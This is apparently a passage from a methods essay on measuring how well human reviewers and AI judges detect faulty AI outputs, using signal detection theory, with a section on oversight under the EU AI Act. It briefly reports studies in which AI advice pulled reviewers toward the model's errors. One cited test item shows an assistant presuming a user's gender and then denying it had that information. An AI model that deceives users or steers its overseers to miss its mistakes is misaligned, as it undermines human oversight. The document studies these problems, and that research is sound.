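| Experts | 78 | 20 | 1.61 | 0.03 |
| Novices | 55 | 12 | 1.30 | 0.52 |

Without the AI-model term or the evaluator and item effects, the probit model gives b₀ = −0.52, b₁ = 1.30, b₂ = 0.49 and b₃ = 0.31. The experts have higher sensitivity and a lower threshold, but the pilot may be too small to establish either difference.

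The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the study were repeated. For a proportion H from n items, the variance of z(H) is approximately:

H(1 − H) / (n × h²)

Here h is the height of the standard bell curve at z(H). The variances for H and F are 0.0196 and 0.0204 for the experts, and 0.0158 and 0.0264 for the novices. They add up to 0.082, and the square root, 0.29, is the standard error of the difference in d'. The standard error of the difference in c is half as large, 0.14, because c is half of a sum of z-values.

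The difference in c is 3.4 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in d' is only 1.1 times its standard error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.25 to 0.87, so the experts could be much better than the novices at telling faulty items from sound ones, or slightly worse.

Even the result for c needs some care, because c also shifts when sensitivity changes. The false-alarm rates are a more direct check. The experts flagged eight more of the sound items than the novices did, with a standard error of about five. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the experts need less evidence to flag an item.

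### How many items and evaluators

A study needs a standard error of about 0.11 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in d' of 0.31 at the 5% significance level. Reaching that standard error takes roughly 660 judgements of faulty items and 660 of sound ones in each group, nearly seven times as many as in the pilot. Confirming the difference in false alarms would take about 330 judgements of sound items per group.

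The 660 judgements can cover fewer than 660 faulty items, since several experts and several novices can judge each one. If an item is equally hard for both groups, its difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. But with too few items, a handful of faults that happen to suit the experts could produce the whole difference.

Evaluators within each group also differ in skill, and adding items does not remove those differences. If each evaluator judges ten faulty and ten sound items, 1,320 judgements require 66 evaluators per group. If d' varies within each group with a standard deviation of 0.4, the study would need about 92. With fewer than 26 per group, it could not reach an 80% chance of detecting the difference, however many items they judged. The image study removed much of this variation by using the analysts as their own comparison. A study of novices and experts cannot do the same,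 because nobody can judge the same items as both.

Samara recommends simulating the study before running it, and the tutorial's example shows why. Its data were simulated with a difference in threshold (c) between two groups but no difference in sensitivity. The estimated difference in c was roughly as expected, but its interval, from −0.04 to 0.64, included zero.

### Two models, two groups of reviewers

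Now suppose the experts from the pilot review ordinary outputs from model A and flag 32% of them, while the novices review model B and flag 25%. Model A looks worse. But correcting each rate for the reviewers' mistakes gives:

model A: (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.78 − 0.20) = 21%

model B: (0.25 − 0.12) / (0.55 − 0.12) = 30%

Model A now looks better. The table shows what each group would report for each model if these corrected rates were exactly right.

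| Reviewers | Model A (21% faulty) | Model B (30% faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32% | 38% |
| Novices | 21% | 25% |

Either group would rank the models correctly if it reviewed both. The wrong ranking comes from comparing the experts' figure for A with the novices' figure for B.

The table also shows why the experts report more failures on the same outputs. On model A, the gap is 11 points. If the novices kept their own d' but adopted the experts' c, they would flag 35% of the outputs, which is more than the experts do. Most of model A's outputs are sound, so at the same c the experts' higher sensitivity prevents more false alarms than it adds hits. If the threshold is measured from the peak of the curve for sound outputs instead, it accounts for about nine of the 11 points and better detection for about two. In this example, the experts report more failures almost entirely because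 their threshold is lower, although they may also be more skilled.

The reversal itself is uncertain, because H and F come from only 100 items each. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a corrected rate. Rewritten for failures, with n ordinary outputs and m known items of each kind, it is:

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × F(1 − F)/m + p² × H(1 − H)/m] / (H − F)²

Even with unlimited ordinary outputs, the corrected rates would have standard errors of 5.7 points for model A and 6.3 for model B. The gap between the corrected rates is 9.5 points, with a standard error of 8.5, so model B could still be better. But the correction shows that the raw figures are not a good reason to call model A worse.

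Having the same group review both models makes the estimated gap much more precise than adding outputs does. If the experts reviewed 2,000 outputs from each model, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.8 points, compared with 9.0 if experts reviewed one model and novices the other. An error in the experts' F would shift both corrected rates by similar amounts, so most of it would cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other.

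These figures treat every output as independent, but outputs for similar tasks may fail together. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem when applying the same correction to comparisons of paper reviews. They repeatedly drew random samples of whole papers, along with new values of H and F, and used the spread of the results as the margin of error. Researchers could do the same here with whole tasks.

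### Planted errors and natural ones

The correction assumes that reviewers catch natural errors as often as planted ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a system that decides whether to withhold AI-written answers to database questions. Checks that relied on an AI judge withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but the system's overall score withheld only 43.7% of answers with natural errors. A planted error often contradicts something else in the answer, while a natural one may be part of a consistent misunderstanding.

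Suppose the experts showed the same pattern, catching 78% of planted faults but only 50% of natural ones. Their 32% flag rate for model A would then imply a true failure rate of (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 40%, rather than 21%.

Including natural faults among the known-faulty items would reveal the difference, but researchers can include only faults that someone has found, and those are probably easier to notice than the rest. Faults discovered through tests or later consequences are better candidates than faults a reviewer spotted.

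The mix of errors also matters. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories and points out that nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. Skill at catching one kind may also not predict skill at catching another. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges are worse at noticing omissions than other errors in clinical notes. The paper cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but did about as well on omissions as on factual errors.

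### When half of the items are faulty

Equal numbers of faulty and sound items suit a comparison of d', but reviewers rarely meet so many faults in practice. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested how the frequency of targets affects people's judgments. They asked 290 people on a medical labelling app to pick out cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. In every group, 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. Mixed in with these were images that gave people feedback on their answers, of which 20% showed cancerous cells for some groups and 50% for others. On the images to be labelled, people in the 50% groups missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

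Evaluators in the crossed study should therefore get no feedback and no hint of how many items are faulty. They may still notice how common the faults are, so the researchers could give some of them a set in which only a fifth of the items are faulty. If signal detection theory describes the evaluators' behaviour, c will differ between the two sets but d' will not. *Represented but misread* (2026) used a similar check on language models that judged whether texts were AI-written, telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written.

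Sensitivity could change as well, because people who expect more faults may check more carefully. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewing financial figures. The model looked up more figures when it was told that errors were more common. It caught 32% of the defective drafts when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People may not behave the same way, but recording how long evaluators spend on each item and what they look up would help show whether they do.

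Including fewer faulty items can also make the corrected rate more precise. When most outputs are sound, errors in F affect that rate more than errors in H, and Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the known items accordingly. For the experts and model A, the best split of 200 known items would be about 157 sound and 43 faulty, which would cut the standard error of the corrected rate from 5.7 points to 4.9. But with 160 sound and 40 faulty items, the standard error of the difference in d' would rise from 0.29 to 0.34. The choice of split therefore depends on whether researchers mainly want to compare the evaluators or the models.

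### When H and F differ between models

Having one group review both models removes most of the error from H and F only if those rates are the same for both models, and they may not be. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people correctly flagged 93.0% of fake images made by Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those made by Gemini-3-Pro. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that people's ability to tell AI-written answers from human ones varied markedly between generations of language models.

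In the two-model example, suppose model B's faults are more convincing, so the experts catch 60% of them instead of 78%. They would then flag 32% of model B's outputs, the same share as for model A. Using the same H for both would give a corrected rate of 21% for each, although the true rates are 21% for model A and 30% for model B.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a more serious case. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But when the AI judge Mistral Large graded both models and the correction used the same error rates for each, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The same rates could not correct both scores properly because the difference between the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

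Correcting each model's results with its own rates removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. H − F was as low as 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge's verdicts on it contained too little information for any correction to work well. The paper recommends reporting H − F for each model, the difference between the two, and a confidence interval for each figure. A shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, it found a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

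The known items should therefore include outputs from both models, with enough of each to estimate H and F separately.

### The "Known Good, Known Bad" protocol

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) uses the same kind of items to test an AI system in the role of evaluator. Lavinda, a chemistry instructor, wrote and checked a sound set of laboratory results for making adipic acid, presented as a student's work. Five variants each contain a fault, such as an impossible yield or 2.75 litres of an ingredient instead of 2.75 millilitres.

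Each case went to ChatGPT in a new conversation with three requests. The first was a routine request to calculate the yield and evaluate the work. The second said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what. The third asked for a line-by-line check. ChatGPT found three of the five faults after the first request and all five after the second, and the third added none.

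After the second request, ChatGPT kept its correct calculation for the sound case but raised speculative doubts about the results. A lower threshold for reporting faults would produce both these doubts and the increase in detected faults. A second look could also have made ChatGPT better at detecting faults, and one sound case is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The protocol scores finding a fault separately from fixing it. In the litres case, ChatGPT first used the impossible quantity in a consistent calculation that gave a yield of 51.2%. After the second request, it identified the wrong unit but gave the same yield, when the correct figure was about 55.5%. If evaluators only had to name the fault, a response like this would count as a hit, so a study of people who must also correct AI work should score their corrections too.

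Lavinda presents the test as a demonstration, and it is too small to estimate error rates. Three hits out of five is compatible with a true hit rate from about 15% to 95%. With only one sound case, even a perfect result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 95%. Each case was run once, and Lavinda scored the answers knowing which cases were faulty. Some variants also changed more than one thing. For example, the case with the wrong melting point also described the product as pure.

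The crossed study could reuse the three requests. After evaluators made their first judgement, researchers would tell them that a colleague had found a problem and ask them to judge the item again. Researchers would have to say this about sound items as often as about faulty ones, so that they could distinguish a real improvement in detection from a greater willingness to find fault.

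## What this means for human oversight of AI

Companies and governments often rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes before they do harm, so it matters how well those people can spot them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to find out. They argue that oversight can't be effective unless overseers reliably detect errors. They would therefore judge overseers by their sensitivity, or ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and by their response bias, or threshold for calling an output faulty.

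The paper offers a framework rather than an experiment, but the distinction between sensitivity and threshold has practical uses. An overseer with low sensitivity may need more time, training in the subject or better evidence, while one with a high threshold may only need to hear that a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary report. Langer, Baum and Schlicker also group the influences on both measures by whether they come from the task (such as a tight deadline), the system (such as an unexplained risk score) or the person (such as knowledge of the subject).

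### When the fault is unfairness

Langer, Baum and Schlicker count unfair outputs as errors too. Someone overseeing a hiring tool might have to notice both when it misreads a candidate's CV and when it rejects her because of her sex. To calculate H and F for unfairness, evaluators must first choose a standard of fairness, because that determines which outputs are faulty.

Reasonable standards can conflict, though. Suppose 100 people from the north of a city and 100 from the south apply for jobs, and 50 of the northerners and 20 of the southerners are qualified. A tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants treats equally qualified people alike, but selects northerners two and a half times as often. A tool that selects 35 people from each area has equal selection rates, but rejects at least 15 qualified northerners. If an overseer flags those rejections, they count as hits if fairness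 means treating equally qualified people alike, and as false alarms if it means equal selection rates. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, acknowledge that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

Jakob and colleagues avoided this problem in their pay-rise experiments by teaching participants a rule that defined who deserved a rise. Real overseers seldom have such a rule, and they often have nothing to compare a decision with. In an example from the same paper, someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how that civil servant treats everyone else. Similarly, an overseer who reviews loan refusals one at a time may not know how other applicants were treated. If a bias shows up only across hundreds of decisions, even a careful and knowledgeable overseer may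 be almost unable to detect it in single cases (a d' near zero). Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, would leave the detection of such biases to people who monitor data from many decisions over days or weeks.

A fairness score is still useful, although these objections limit what it can mean. An organisation can state which standard it used and report H and F separately for each standard that its critics defend.

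### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise the article, overseers should understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its outputs correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust those outputs too much. They should also be able to override an output or stop the system.

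Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

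Current legislation defines neither the criteria for adequate supervision of AI nor the skills overseers need, according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a study of how people absorb an AI system's biases. Laux (2023) warns in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that nobody can yet say in general how reliable overseers are, and that oversight can create a false sense of security if overseers systematically fail.

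### Checklists and detection tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to check whether an organisation complies. An auditor could work through a checklist, confirming for instance that the overseer has been told about automation bias and has had training, and that there is a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether the overseers detect its errors, step in when they should and override bad decisions correctly.

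A checklist takes little effort, but an overseer who approves every output could pass it. This person's H and F would both be zero, and they would provide no protection. Testing would expose the problem, but it takes time and people who know how to run experiments. The results may not carry over to another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test. Small businesses would find testing especially hard.

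Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the checklist with a detection test, which would be used where the checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result for an overseer who detects nothing. A small detection test for every high-risk use would be safer. With 50 faulty and 50 sound items at ten minutes each, it would take about 17 hours per overseer. If the true H were 0.60, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify an overseer who misses nearly everything, but not to rank two good ones.

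Detecting an error is also only part of preventing harm. Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which depends on whether overseers can act on what they notice. A radiologist may see that an AI tool has overlooked bleeding on a head scan but be unable to correct the report in time. If overseers catch 80% of errors and correct half of those, 60% still get through. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. A good test therefore tracks each planted error until someone corrects it or it reaches the point of use.

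### What happens when AI helps the reviewers

As AI outputs become longer and more complex, reviewers may need AI help to check them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied how this help affects people's judgement. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deceptive messages from AI systems and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Each item received three judgements without help and three with each of two kinds of help. The researchers treated each set of three as a committee and used the most common answer as its decision.

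For one kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave raters up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Raters couldn't see which one Sonnet favoured. For the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Committees were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. The overall changes are small because gains on some items offset losses on others. On items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. On items that the models got right, committee accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. The table gives these results as numbers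 of items.

| Outcome per 1,000 items | Without help | With that model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong, committee right | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right, committee wrong | 155 | 107 |
| Gemini wrong, committee right | 132 | 80 |
| Gemini right, committee wrong | 142 | 69 |

If people are there to catch the AI's errors, the relevant measure is how often they are right when the AI is wrong. The committees made 44% fewer corrections with Sonnet's help and 39% fewer with Gemini's, although their overall accuracy hardly changed.

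In one item, for example, an AI assistant gave an answer that presumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three raters who worked without help correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the claim was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw its candidate answers agreed, even though the correct answer was also on their list. In a test of detecting deception, raters who chose from such a list picked the right answer only 11% of the time when it was listed but Sonnet preferred a wrong one. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have found its reasons for the wrong answer more convincing.

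These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model. The helpers lacked web search, while the versions that answered alone could search the web for two of the eight datasets. On one of those two, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's candidate answers, and poorer advice may explain much of the drop. On a set of questions about when to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

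### Did the help change the threshold or the sensitivity?

The robot tasks allow a rough answer. Here, an unsafe instruction counts as a fault, and refusing an instruction counts as a flag. On unsafe instructions that spelled out the objects and actions involved, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help, and 84.9% with Gemini's. Accuracy on safe instructions rose with help, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell, as they would with a higher threshold for flagging.

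Sensitivity may also have changed, but Shi and colleagues don't report accuracy on safe instructions, so readers can't calculate d' from the paper. If committees without help wrongly refused 20% of safe instructions, their d' would be about 2.11. The table shows what different false-alarm rates with Sonnet's help would then imply.

| Condition | H | F (hypothetical) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 0.897 | 0.20 | 2.11 |
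| Sonnet's help, small fall in F | 0.812 | 0.15 | 1.92 |
| Sonnet's help, moderate fall in F | 0.812 | 0.11 | 2.11 |
| Sonnet's help, large fall in F | 0.812 | 0.05 | 2.53 |

Unassisted committees refused instructions more readily than Sonnet did. They correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. They also wrongly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that they accepted. Sonnet's help may therefore have drawn committees towards its higher threshold for refusing. This explanation fits Gemini less well, because unassisted committees caught more unsafe instructions than Gemini did, with about the same number of false alarms.

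Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, while 21 had Sonnet's help and 43 had Gemini's. The 11 made an average of about 175 judgements each, so a few unusually cautious people could account for much of the difference. If the shift is real, it matters even without a change in sensitivity, because a robot that carries out a dangerous instruction usually does more harm than one that refuses a safe one.

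### When reviewers stop saying "I don't know"

Reviewers must recognise that they are unsure before they can ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice affects this. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions their AI model almost always got wrong, so accepting its advice would rarely help.

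In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments that didn't pay for accuracy, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with no money at stake averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

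Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder at every question. People with AI then declined 8% of the time, up from 2% without payment, but people without AI declined 41% of the time. These results imply that people with AI lost an average of about six cents per question, while people without it lost about half a cent. The pattern was much the same when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

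Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who see a fluent answer lower their threshold for answering, so they respond even when they know little about the question. But average confidence rose, and a lower threshold alone would probably have reduced it by adding answers that people felt unsure about. People may instead have treated the AI's answer as strong evidence. The researchers leave open whether trust, effort or something else is responsible. They also didn't test advice that is usually right, which would often be sensible to accept.

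The experiments concern answering questions rather than reviewing outputs, but they suggest that review forms should let reviewers refer an output to someone else. A form that offers only "pass" and "fail" hides doubt. Peh and colleagues recommend something similar for people who work with AI under written rules. If no rule is broken but something seems wrong, they should raise it with whoever is responsible for the decision instead of blocking the work. If reviewers refer 10% of 1,000 outputs and each takes a specialist 15 minutes, the referrals will take 25 hours of specialists' time. Anyone calculating H and F also has to decide in advance whether a referral counts as a flag.

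Reviewers could also record their own verdict before they see the AI's, which Shi and colleagues consider promising. Another option they mention is to show reviewers the evidence the AI found without its conclusion. Both would probably slow reviews, and in the researchers' own data, extra time did not consistently improve accuracy.

### Combining two reviewers

Two reviewers can catch more faults than one, or raise fewer false alarms, depending on how an organisation combines their verdicts. Suppose each has H = 0.60 and F = 0.10, and their mistakes are independent. If an objection from either is enough to flag an output, a fault gets through only when both miss it:

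H = 1 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.84

F = 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.19

If both have to object, then:

H = 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

F = 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

A single reviewer here has a d' of 1.53. A pair has a d' of 1.87 if one objection is enough and 1.97 if both must object, so under either rule the pair distinguishes faulty outputs from sound ones better than one reviewer does. The rules differ mainly in the pair's threshold for objecting.

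Whether to flag an output when either reviewer objects or only when both do depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. Compared with using one reviewer, flagging on either objection catches 12 more faults but adds about 86 false alarms. Requiring both objections misses 12 more faults but removes about 86 false alarms. Flagging on either objection is therefore better if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, and requiring both is better otherwise.

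The choice of rule also affects how many outputs the second reviewer has to check. That reviewer needs to see only the 125 outputs the first one flagged if both have to object, but the other 875 if either objection is enough. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has flagged every output in the pile will probably flag more readily, so it helps to mix in some that the colleague passed.

Mistakes are rarely independent. Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same faults, and a subtle fault is hard for everyone. A second reviewer adds hits only on the 40% of faults that the first one misses. With independent mistakes, the second reviewer catches 60% of those. If the faults that escape one reviewer also tend to escape the other, that share falls. For a correlation ρ between their verdicts on faulty outputs, the chance that both miss a fault is:

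(1 − H)² + ρH(1 − H)

The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between which items human committees got right and which items AI models got right. The correlation between Sonnet and Gemini was 0.60. Those figures cover all kinds of items, so the table uses them only as plausible values.

| Rule | Correlation | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | – | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 |
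| Either objects | 0 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 1.87 |
| Either objects | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 1.67 |
| Either objects | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 1.61 |
| Both object | 0 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1.97 |
| Both object | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.57 |
| Both object | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.53 |

At a correlation of 0.60, the second reviewer catches only 24% of the faults that the first one misses. Requiring both to object then does not improve d', and an organisation could get about the same result by asking one reviewer to flag less readily. A person and an AI model may therefore make a better pair than two AI models, even if the person is less accurate than either model. But the person has to judge the output without the AI's advice, because advice can make the pair's mistakes more alike.

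*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a way to keep the judgements separate. A person and an AI system each judge the case, and a second person decides if they disagree. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and all mistakes are independent, this procedure is right 82.6% of the time and needs the second person in 38% of cases. If people are right only 60% of the time, the procedure is right 74.4% of the time, which is worse than using the AI alone. So independent human judgement has to be fairly accurate before it is worth adding.

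### What organisations should publish

An organisation that publishes a failure rate should also publish its reviewers' H and F, and the standard they applied. Suppose two companies each report a 2% failure rate for their AI system, and reviewers at both wrongly flag 0.5% of sound outputs. If one company's reviewers catch 90% of faults and the other's catch 25%, the true failure rates are about 1.7% and 6.1%, but customers who saw only the reported 2% would think the systems equally good.

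Measuring H and F requires known-faulty and known-good items, which are expensive to make. Publishing the results also hurts a company commercially, because a company that reports an H of 0.25 will look worse than one that has never measured it. For that reason, few companies will probably publish voluntarily, and large customers or regulators may have to require it.

A low number of complaints does not show that a system is reliable, because users never react to many failures. Suppose one system fails 10% of the time and its users report 5% of the failures, while another fails 3% of the time and its users report 40%. The worse system gets 5 complaints per 1,000 outputs and the better one gets 12. Organisations should therefore also review a random sample of outputs that nobody complained about. The sample has to be large. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer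 who catches every fault would need to check about 300 outputs and find no faults. A reviewer who catches 60% of faults (H = 0.60) would need to check about 500 and find none.

### Keeping the numbers up to date

Published values of H and F go out of date when reviewers leave or the AI model changes. One expert whom Russell and colleagues tested did well on one model's articles but missed most of those written by a newer model. An organisation should measure its reviewers again before relying on their verdicts about a new model.

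Adding a few known-faulty items to ordinary work is cheaper, but it takes longer to reveal a problem. If a reviewer sees five of these items a week and H falls from 0.70 to 0.50, it takes about eight weeks to distinguish the drop clearly from chance. By then the reviewer may have passed many faulty outputs. The organisation also has to make sure nobody acts on the planted errors, which could be dangerous in a hospital.

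### Setting thresholds and assigning experts

Reviewers can rate how likely each output is to be faulty, and whoever is responsible for the system can decide which ratings lead to action. Individual reviewers shouldn't have to set their own threshold by guessing how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the earlier example of a six-point rating scale, flagging outputs rated "possibly faulty" as well as those given the two stronger ratings raised H from 58% to 78% and F from 8% to 20%. If 5% of outputs are faulty, that change catches ten more faults per 1,000 outputs and adds 114 false alarms. It is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. The people who deal with the flags also need time for the extra ones, or they may start to ignore them.

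Expert time is also limited. It is best used where experts would catch the most additional faults compared with the people who would otherwise do the review, and these aren't always the outputs that fail most often. The table gives a hypothetical example in which both groups have the same false-alarm rate.

| Type of output | Share faulty | Novices' H | Experts' H | Extra faults caught by experts per 100 outputs |
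|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters | 5% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Tax calculations | 10% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Long-range forecasts | 40% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 |

The experts should review the tax calculations first, even though the forecasts are faulty four times as often. The forecasts should come first if a fault in one did more than two and a half times as much harm as a fault in a tax calculation. To make this comparison, an organisation needs H for both groups on each type of output, so it needs many more known items than a single overall test requires.

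The AI's own confidence may be a poor basis for deciding which outputs go to a person. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, using automatic rules to choose between the AI's answer and the human committee's. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of whichever source was better on its own. On unsafe robot instructions, one rule kept the AI's answer whenever the model's repeated attempts all agreed. With Sonnet, this rule overrode 39 correct refusals by the human committees because the model had given the same wrong answer every time. Sorting outputs by subject avoids relying on the model's confidence, and experts should also see a random share of the outputs for which the AI's confidence appears high.
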